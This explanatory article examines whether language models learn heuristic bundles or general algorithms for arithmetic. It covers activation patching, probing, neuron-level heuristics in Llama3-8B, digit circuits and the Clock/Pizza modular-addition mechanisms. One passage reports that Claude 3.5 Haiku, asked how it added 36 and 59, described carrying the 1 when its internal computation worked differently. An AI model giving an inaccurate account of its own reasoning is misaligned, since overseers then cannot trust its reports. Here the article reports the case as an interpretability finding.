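# Heuristic bundles and general algorithms in what neural networks learn from easy instances

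## What separates a bundle of heuristics from a general algorithm?

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs match a set of training examples. Nobody writes the procedure it learns. For a task such as addition, that procedure may be a general algorithm, a single procedure that gives the right answer for every instance of the task, whatever its size. It may also be a heuristic bundle, a collection of narrow rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer. Each rule, or heuristic, responds to one pattern in the input and favors certain answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call such a bundle a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and plain memorization.

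A bundle of heuristics and a general algorithm can give the same answers on easy instances, which are short or small and resemble the training examples, but completely different answers on longer or larger ones.

### One sum, three solutions

One way for a network to get 95 from 36 + 59 is to look it up. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a network with enough capacity could store the sum of each pair.

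A bundle of rules does the same job with far fewer entries. Suppose a network holds rules of the following kinds, and every rule that applies gives one vote to each answer it allows:

- Rough size: a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 55 to 59 gives something from 90 to 98.
- Last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- Parity: an even number plus an odd number gives an odd number.

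The answer 95 fits all three rules (right size, right ending, odd). The numbers 91, 93 and 97 fit two (right size, odd), as does every other number ending in 5 (right ending, odd). All other numbers fit one or none. Adding up the matches therefore picks out 95, even though no single rule does.

This works for every two-digit sum. Cut the numbers from 10 to 99 into 18 blocks of five. The sums from any two blocks span nine consecutive numbers, and no two of nine consecutive numbers end in the same digit. So 18 × 18 = 324 size rules and 100 last-digit rules cover all 8,100 cases without a single error. (Parity is redundant here, though it would still narrow things down if a last-digit rule failed to fire.)

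Column addition starts from the right: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, write 9. In general, if column *i* has digits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c* (zero in the rightmost column), then

written digit = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 10

next carry = 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 10, otherwise 0

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten.

For two fifty-digit numbers, the lookup table would need about 8 × 10^99 entries. The last-digit and parity rules still hold, but none of the 324 size rules covers numbers above 99. Coarser size rules would not help much, because even if they fixed the two leading digits of the answer, some 47 digits between those and the last one would remain undetermined. Extending the size rules in blocks of five to fifty-digit numbers would take about 3 × 10^98 rules. Column addition needs no new rules because it repeats the same step fifty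 times.

All three methods score 100% on two-digit sums, so the score can't show which one a network has learned. The usual safeguard in machine learning, testing on examples withheld from training, exposes the table because it has no entry for a withheld pair. This test might not expose the bundle, since a network could learn the 424 size and last-digit rules from a fraction of the 8,100 pairs and then get the rest right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, makes the general point that two models with identical input–output behavior may be running radically different computations, one robust and one brittle.

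Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't settle whether it used heuristics or a general algorithm. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path computed the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The researchers also acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the calculation may involve more than these two paths.

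The remaining options are to test the network on harder instances or to examine its internals. Harder instances are easy to generate, and the bundle above would fail on them immediately. But the results are harder to interpret than they seem. A network might have learned the right procedure for a single column and still fail at fifty digits because it assigns digits to the wrong columns. Another might succeed at fifty digits and fail at five hundred.

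### What counts as a general algorithm

A third term, "shortcut", overlaps with these two. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a task like addition, a shortcut fits the training instances through a regularity that does not hold for the whole task. Unlike "bundle", the term describes where a solution fails, not how it is built. The 424 rules are both a bundle and a shortcut, but a shortcut can also be a single rule. For example, a network trained only on sums of the form *n* + 0 could get every one right by copying the first number.

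"General algorithm" is harder to pin down, because a trained network is a finite object and nobody can test it on every size of input. Three marks help:

1. It gives correct answers at any size.
2. It reuses the same step, as column addition treats the fortieth column exactly like the first.
3. It produces intermediate results that the answer depends on. If some fault set the carry in 36 + 59 to zero, column addition would return 85.

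*Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (2021) similarly counts a learned sorting procedure as an algorithmic solution only if it handles lists of any length and any initial order and is abstract enough to work on new instances without retraining.

Each of the three marks is a matter of degree. Column addition contains a small stored table, the hundred one-digit sums, and the bundle contains a rule (last digit) that is correct at any size, so memorized pieces alone don't show which kind of solution a network has learned. A network could add in blocks of three digits, looking up the sum within each block and carrying between blocks. Or it could reuse one step correctly for twenty columns and fail at the twenty-first. A network can also have one mark without another, since an intermediate result may drive the answer even if the network handles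 only two-digit numbers. It is therefore sensible to judge most trained networks by how far their solutions meet each mark.

### How a transformer computes an answer

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, as Nikankin and colleagues note, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and the answer 158 is one token. Column addition would not fit this input naturally, because the digits are not separate tokens.

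The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and neither overwrites the vector at a position. They add to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector at layer *L* is

h(*L*) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to *L*, of (attention output + feed-forward output)

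Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions it can read from and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. In an addition problem, a head can move information about an operand to the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

The feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activation, a number that depends on the incoming vector. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. After the final layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a reference vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities.

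Since everything before that final comparison was addition, the logit of a token is itself a sum of contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) rearranges the model's equations so that each component contributes directly to the output logits. (Transformers also rescale their vectors along the way, which makes the decomposition approximate.)

This means a real transformer could use the voting scheme for 36 + 59. A neuron provides one such vote if it is active when the sum is between 90 and 98 and its output raises the logits of the tokens 90 to 98. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that does this for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. The design also allows column addition, but that requires one component to compute a carry and a later one to read it, whereas a bundle needs little beyond the summing that a transformer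 already does.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Researchers call the subset of components that carries out a given task a circuit. They find circuits mainly by activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, replace a chosen component's activation with its value from another input, and see whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

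Both solutions to 36 + 59 give 95, but the same method can tell them apart. Suppose a researcher finds a component that might hold the carry and replaces its activation with the one from 16 + 21, where 6 + 1 produces no carry. If the component does hold the carry, the ones digit stays 5, the tens digit loses its extra 1, and the model should answer 85. If it holds a rough-size rule instead, the patch changes the range to the one for 16 + 21, which is 35 to 43. The last-digit rule still favors numbers ending in 5, so the model should answer 35.

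Real results are seldom this clear. Patching one component may shift the logits without changing the top answer, so the experimenter has to choose how to measure the effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat this choice as one of the method's main pitfalls. They also list other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

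Ablation is a cruder method that tests whether a behavior needs a component. Researchers switch the component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much performance drops. They can also keep only a proposed circuit and ablate everything else, to test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behavior. Nikankin and colleagues did this by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average over arithmetic prompts. They then measured how much of the model's score for the correct answer survived, on a scale where 0 means that every component is averaged out and 1 means the intact model. Researchers call this measure the circuit's faithfulness.

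If ablating a component doesn't change a network's behavior, that is weak evidence that the component is unused, because networks often have redundant routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior. A network could therefore rely mainly on a general algorithm and partly on heuristics, or the reverse.

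A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations, without changing the network. If a probe can recover the carry from the activations at some layer, then information about the carry is present there. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, this correlation doesn't show that the network uses the carry in its own predictions, because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the network is finished. The information might be left over from earlier processing, or the probe might be assembling the carry from simpler quantities.

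Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, built a case where the gap is unusually visible. They trained small transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the correct output is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digit at position 0 is 15, the digit at position 1 is also 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. The formula suggests an algorithm in stages: compute the power B^D, divide, round down, take the remainder. Across three training runs from different random starting weights, the networks answered 99.83% of held-out number–base combinations correctly.

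Probes made the staged algorithm look very plausible. At the position of the token for D, a linear probe recovered B^D perfectly (R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of variation the probe explains) and the rounded quotient almost perfectly (0.96). Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the activations made these quantities easier to read. But untrained networks with random weights also allowed substantial decoding of the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as good as after training, which was a reason for caution.

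Darade and Thorat then patched the model, replacing what the answer positions read from D's position with what they would have read under a different prompt. If the quotient travels along this route, patching from a prompt with a different N should change the answer, because the quotient depends on N. But 100% of the answers stayed the same, and the same held for a different B. When the prompt differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the other prompt. The route therefore carried the digit position and nothing else that affected the output, even though a probe could read the quotient there.

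The result rules out one natural place for the textbook procedure, in ten-layer networks on one task, but it doesn't show that the networks lack an algorithm. A wider search for a sufficient circuit found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that merge near the output, and what happens at the merge is still unknown. Darade and Thorat also say that high accuracy on held-out combinations within the trained range does not prove that the networks generalize without limit.

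Some quantities that probes read do drive behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into component features and compared those that mattered to both a probe and the model's output with those that mattered only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features. The probe alone could not have distinguished the shared features from the probe-only ones, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming them with interventions. To test the carry in 36 + 59, an experimenter would find the activation pattern that a probe reads as "carry 1", change it to "carry 0" during the run, and check whether the model answers 85.

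## How do language models combine heuristics to do arithmetic?

Nikankin and colleagues searched for heuristics in four language models that had learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older and weaker models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of their detailed results are for Llama3-8B. With operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token, it gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions (where only the whole part of the quotient counts).

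"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses 226 − 68 = 158 as its running example, which takes two borrows on paper. Since 8 is more than 6, you borrow from the tens column and write 16 − 8 = 8. That leaves a 1 in the tens column, which is less than 6, so you borrow again, write 11 − 6 = 5, and have a 1 left in the hundreds column. Llama3-8B has to produce 158 as a single token, without writing down any of these steps.

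### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

The search began with activation patching, one component at a time. For a prompt such as 226 − 68, the replacement activations came from a random second prompt with a different answer, such as 21 + 17. Call the original answer *r* (158) and the other answer *r′* (38). If P is a token's probability before the patch and P* its probability afterwards, the component's effect is

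effect = ½ × [ (P*(*r′*) − P(*r′*)) / P(*r′*) + (P(*r*) − P*(*r*)) / P*(*r*) ]

The effect is large when the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely. A patch that doubled the probability of 38 and halved that of 158 would have an effect of 1.

Feed-forward layers had much larger effects than attention heads, and only a few heads mattered. Three of these are used for all four operators, and each copies information about one token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the equals sign. Blocking earlier attention into those three tokens' positions didn't hurt performance, so each head seems to carry information only about its own token. The model apparently first combines the two operands at the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty.

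The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. The measure uses the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so a value just below 1 can mean that another token scored slightly higher than the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe the average as 96% of the model's performance, but it isn't the share of answers that were correct.

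High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit in a mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task. Circuits found from each task alone failed on the other task (the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition), so the mixed circuit contained two mechanisms. The 0.96 faithfulness therefore indicates where Llama3-8B does arithmetic, but not how many procedures it uses there. When Rai and colleagues compared variants of the addition task, they found no pair in which each variant's circuit failed on the other, so they have no strong evidence that addition itself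 splits into separate mechanisms.

To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 number tokens. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onward. From that point on, the circuit consists almost entirely of feed-forward layers, so the model probably produces the answer in these layers.

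The researchers then patched individual neurons in these layers. Keeping the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so the researchers analyzed separate neuron-level circuits for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

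### When a neuron counts as a heuristic

A neuron can be described by the inputs that activate it and the vector it writes. To study the inputs, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and plotted these activations as a grid. Many grids showed simple patterns, such as evenly spaced stripes or a diagonal band where the arithmetic result lies in a certain interval.

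Nikankin and colleagues used the "logit lens" to find which number tokens a neuron's output supports. This method compares the neuron's output vector directly with the model's reference vectors for tokens, as if nothing else contributed to the answer. In "direct" heuristics, the neuron supports the same results that activate it, as in the neuron for results between 150 and 180. In "indirect" heuristics, the neuron responds to one operand, and its output often supports no sensible set of answers. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply features for later layers. If so, the bundle has some internal order, since some rules provide inputs to others.

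Looking through the grids by eye gave them five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Addition: results from 240 to 270. Most strongly supported tokens: 254, 255, 253 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction: results divisible by 8. Most strongly supported tokens: 192, 384, 288 |
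| Pattern | The digits fit a template | Addition: results ending in 64. Most strongly supported tokens: 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtraction: supports 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a set of two to four numbers (division only) | Division: results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

The pattern neuron supports 163 as well as 164, so the rules are not exact.

A few rules of these types can single out 158. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results ending in 8, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. The first rule allows 31 numbers. Only 158, 168 and 178 also fit the second, and of those only 158 fits the third. The real model adds up many more contributions, most of them weaker and less tidy.

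An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. For example, in subtraction with operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 prompts have a result from 150 to 180. To test whether a neuron matched the rule for that range, the procedure took the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron scored highest and counted how many had a result in the range. If at least 60% did, the neuron counted as an instance of the rule. For direct heuristics, a neuron's score on a prompt was its activation multiplied by how strongly its output supported the right answer. For indirect heuristics, the score was the activation alone. A neuron could match several rules.

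By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons per operator were heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues inspected some of the rest and found no recognizable pattern.

The 91% is more impressive for matches to narrow rules than to broad ones, because a neuron that responded at random would overlap with any rule by roughly the share of prompts that the rule covers. The rule "result from 150 to 180" covers about 9% of subtractions, so an overlap of 60% is far above chance. "First operand is even" covers half of all prompts, so the same overlap is much less striking. About three quarters of the products in the multiplication task are even, so under the published description of the procedure, a neuron with no preference could be classified as a detector of even products. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by hand, balancing false matches against missed ones, because there are no true labels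 to check against.

### Switching heuristics off

Labels alone don't show that the model uses these neurons as the labels suggest, so Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't. If a group of neurons handles even first operands, setting it to zero should reduce accuracy more on prompts like 226 − 68 than on prompts like 227 − 68.

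On average it did work this way. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell from 95% to 66%, a larger drop than on the others. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts where their rule should apply, and several unrelated heuristics support each answer, so the remaining ones can often still produce it.

A second experiment therefore removed many kinds of heuristic at once, choosing them separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, the researchers would find every rule that fits 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and switch off the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off an equal number of neurons from heuristics that didn't fit the prompt. The effect appeared in all four models and was strongest in the two Llama models.

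This is good evidence that the labels pick out the neurons that matter for a particular prompt, but weaker evidence that those neurons work as separate rules. For direct heuristics, the matching score includes how strongly a neuron supports the right answer, so the best-scoring neurons tend to promote 158. Removing them would lower accuracy whether they were independent rules or parts of a more organized procedure.

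A model might answer a prompt incorrectly because too few neurons match it, or because the matching neurons give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Total support for the right token was slightly higher in the correct group, which is consistent with the second.

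However, the sample and the difference are both small. The comparison also measured only the support for the right answer. A model can get 226 − 68 wrong because 158 has too little support or because 168 has too much, and these results don't show which is the cause.

### The bundle during training

A model could start with one method and later replace it with another. Small networks sometimes do this during grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has fitted its training examples. The heuristics in a finished language model might likewise have replaced an earlier mechanism.

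Nikankin and colleagues studied how the heuristics developed in Pythia-6.9B, using published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At the intermediate checkpoints, the heuristics that would remain in the final model accounted on average for 79% of all heuristics' contribution to performance. The others contributed less and gradually fell out of use.

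The researchers also repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation at each checkpoint, switching off 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. Switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while switching off random heuristic neurons reduced it far less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

That seems a fair reading for Pythia-6.9B after step 23,000, but the model is a poor proxy for one that is good at arithmetic. At the end of training, it correctly answers only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The ablations used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the subtraction results cover only the few cases where it succeeds. Llama3-8B, which gets almost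 all of its subtractions right, might have developed differently during training.

### Digits, words and code

All of these experiments used bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". The same subtraction can be written as a word problem about someone who gives away 68 of 226 apples, or as a line of Python, and models are often better at one form than another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of their multiplications as bare expressions, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. They asked whether the model uses the same neurons for all three forms.

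They ranked neurons separately for each form, in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, and took the neurons that ranked highly in all three lists. The lists overlapped most at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form.

Naganna and colleagues then tested the shared neurons by setting all the other neurons in the later feed-forward layers to their average values. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's support for the right answer in addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division required more neurons. When they set the shared neurons to their average values instead, performance fell quickly, while doing the same to equally many random neurons had little effect. Neither test changed attention or the earlier layers, so the results cover only the last part of the computation.

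Naganna and colleagues also used problems that the model solved in one form but got wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When the model had failed on a bare expression but succeeded on code or a word problem, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications, using circuits of about 50 neurons per layer. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

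Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activation states of a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The repair shows that the same neurons can write the answer in every form. But from layer 16 on, a successful run may already contain the answer, so copying it into the failed run would fix that run wherever the mistake happened. The mistake might have happened earlier, for example in attention heads that failed to bring the right operands to the last position.

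It is less certain whether the neurons also play the same role in each form. Naganna and colleagues sorted them with Nikankin and colleagues' procedure, grouping the rules into families such as "result range" or "operand modulo". In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of labelled neurons had exactly the same families in all three forms, with 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operators. Shuffling the labels at random never gave more than about 9% for any operator, so the consistency is real, but most neurons gained or lost at least one family when the form changed.

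The procedure also left more neurons unlabeled in division than in addition. It found a family for 424 of the 768 shared division neurons (55%) and 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons (76%). In multiplication it labeled every shared neuron in all three models, as one would expect if a rule such as "result is even" is too easy to satisfy.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, reached a similar result at the level of whole circuits, with five models from three families. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the circuit for calculating "two times one plus three" much more than it resembled the circuit for spelling out the same expression. The separation wasn't complete, since in Llama-3.1-8B the spelling circuit could also do the calculation reasonably well. So the circuit seems to depend mainly on what the model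 has to do with the numbers, and less on how they are written.

This evidence does not favor a bundle of heuristics over a general algorithm. A general procedure for subtraction would work on both word problems about apples and problems written in digits, and so would a set of rules about 226 and 68, as long as earlier layers extract the two numbers first.

### Does it follow that there is no algorithm?

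The strongest claim in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is its title. Belinkov, one of the paper's four authors, is more cautious in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), which describes a "bag of heuristic hypothesis", something between memorization and generalization. The caution seems right, because the experiments show that neurons with recognizable activation patterns produce most of the answer, but these neurons could be more organized than the word "bag" suggests.

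Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of heuristic. They looked at grids of activations, named the patterns they recognized, and counted how many neurons fitted those patterns. Someone who starts with different categories may describe the same neurons differently. *Close enough?* (2026) summarizes a rival account, in which models represent numbers with periodic functions and arrange them on a helix.

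Nikankin and colleagues built the circuit, trained the probes and ran the ablations on prompts that the model had answered correctly. This reduces noise, but a procedure that often fails, such as unreliable borrowing, would be easiest to detect in the model's mistakes. The tests also used only whole numbers up to 1,000, each a single token, so they don't cover the larger numbers for which a bundle of heuristics and a general algorithm would give different answers.

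Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found signs that the same Llama3-8B processes numbers digit by digit, although the digits are not separate tokens. They measured how well each neuron's activation separates problems by the digits in one column, for example additions whose last digits are 7 and 1 from those with other last digits. From these measurements, they identified groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds.

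Then they patched one group at a time. For example, they replaced the activations of the units group in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, patching produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the units group, 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. Interventions in Llama3-70B and Olmo 2 7B also shifted probability mainly toward the predicted answer, although they changed the final answer less often in Llama3-70B.

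Baeumel and colleagues propose that some heuristics may be fragments of circuits for individual digits. For example, a neuron that supports results from 900 to 999 is a range heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, but it also detects a 9 in the hundreds place, and Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in their hundreds group. They found a neuron for even results in their units group. Their check was informal and covered the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group in each layer. The groups are also very large. On average, about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Some heuristics also don't fit the proposal easily, such as divisibility by 8, which depends on all three digits.

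Digit circuits would not amount to column arithmetic unless something carried between them. Baeumel and colleagues selected their neurons on problems without carries, then tested carrying separately. They patched the units-digit neurons in 347 + 231 with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The patch should change the answer from 578 to 572, or to 582 if it also transfers the carry. The model shifted mainly toward answers like 572, so the carry probably comes from somewhere else in the network. The equivalent step in subtraction is crucial for 226 − 68, because three digit circuits that each subtracted without borrowing would return 268 instead of 158.

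By the three marks of a general algorithm, this is still a bundle of heuristics, though a more orderly one. The model doesn't appear to reuse one step for every column, since largely separate neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. Nobody has shown that it computes an intermediate carry that the answer depends on. There is also no reason to expect a group of neurons for the ten-thousands in a model whose tokens hold at most three digits.

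Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read and write one digit per token could work differently, because they run the whole network again for each digit of the answer and might apply the same step every time. Baeumel and colleagues studied one such model, Gemma 2 9B, as it produces the first digit of a three-digit sum. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens that shrinks sharply after a few layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens group may check whether there will be a carry. They patched only the hundreds group, which included most of the neurons in each layer, so it is unclear whether Gemma repeats one procedure for every digit or uses a new set of rules for each.

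## Is trigonometric addition in language models a general algorithm?

The main alternative to the heuristics account is that language models add by trigonometry. On this view, a model represents each number as a position on a dial and adds two numbers by turning the dial, the way a clock's hour hand moves three hours from 10 to 1. Researchers first found this method in very small networks. If large models use it too, a single operation could replace hundreds of narrow rules.

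### Adding with dials

Adding angles on a dial can give the last digit of a sum without a table of one-digit sums. If a full turn stands for ten units, each unit takes up 36°. The number 36 is then at 36 × 36° = 1,296°, which is three full turns plus 216°. By the same calculation, 59 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

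The first dial gives only the last digit of the answer, because 5, 15 and 95 all sit at 180°. A second dial has 100 units to the turn, so each unit takes up 3.6°. On this dial, 36 sits at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°, and the sum is 342°, the position of 95. The second dial could give the full answer for sums below 100, but neighboring numbers are so close together on it that a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96 without the first dial to fix the last digit.

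A network doesn't store an angle directly. It stores the coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 360° divided by the period, the number of units in a full turn. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't give the coordinates of their sum. The correct formulas involve multiplication:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

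The network then has to turn this point into an answer. It can score each candidate *c* by how close *c* lies to the point:

score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 if *c* sits in exactly the same place and −1 if it sits on the opposite side. With several dials, the scores add up. For 36 + 59, using periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and giving each dial equal weight, four of the candidates score as follows:

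| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The answer 96 scores far below 95, but 85 scores close to 95 because the two differ only on the slowest dial. The answer 195 scores the same as 95, because all four periods divide 100 and numbers exactly 100 apart therefore have the same position on every dial. The network needs a longer period or some other record of rough size to separate them.

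### Clocks and pizzas

The tie doesn't matter in modular addition, where numbers wrap around, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how small transformers develop a method for this task during training. They found that the networks use trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation about a circle, and confirmed this by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular waves. The networks use several circles at once, each with its own frequency. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls these the "key frequencies".

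In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm and described an alternative that needs no multiplication. They trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention weights so that attention could only average the two numbers' points.

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The point halfway between them lies at 210°. Double that angle and you get 420°, or 60° past a full turn, which is the position of 2. This is the Pizza algorithm, so called because the averaged points lie all over the inside of the circle, like toppings. Doubling the angle requires something like an absolute value, which a feed-forward layer can easily build. The score for a candidate becomes

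score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The method's weakness is that the first factor shrinks as *a* and *b* move apart on the circle and is zero when they are opposite. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still prone to errors.

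Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the network's number vectors. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Each circle spaces the numbers differently (the step from 0 to 1 was 17/59 of a turn on one and 3/59 on another), so two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close on another. Much of this network's accuracy therefore came from adding up several unreliable answers, as a bundle of heuristics also does.

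It took longer to establish how the feed-forward layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had verified the doubling only by running every possible input through the layer. It explains the doubling as a numerical integration that the layer's neurons carry out together.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks aren't really different. They start from earlier evidence that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*:

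input = cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

Each neuron learns two fixed offsets, φ₁ and φ₂. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group form a flat disc, the same one that the Pizza's averaged points form. If the offsets vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records the positions of *a* and *b* separately. The disc is a projection of the torus.

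Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found mostly discs, with both fixed attention and the ordinary attention that was expected to produce Clocks. They also tested a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock and found a disc there too. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of its neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

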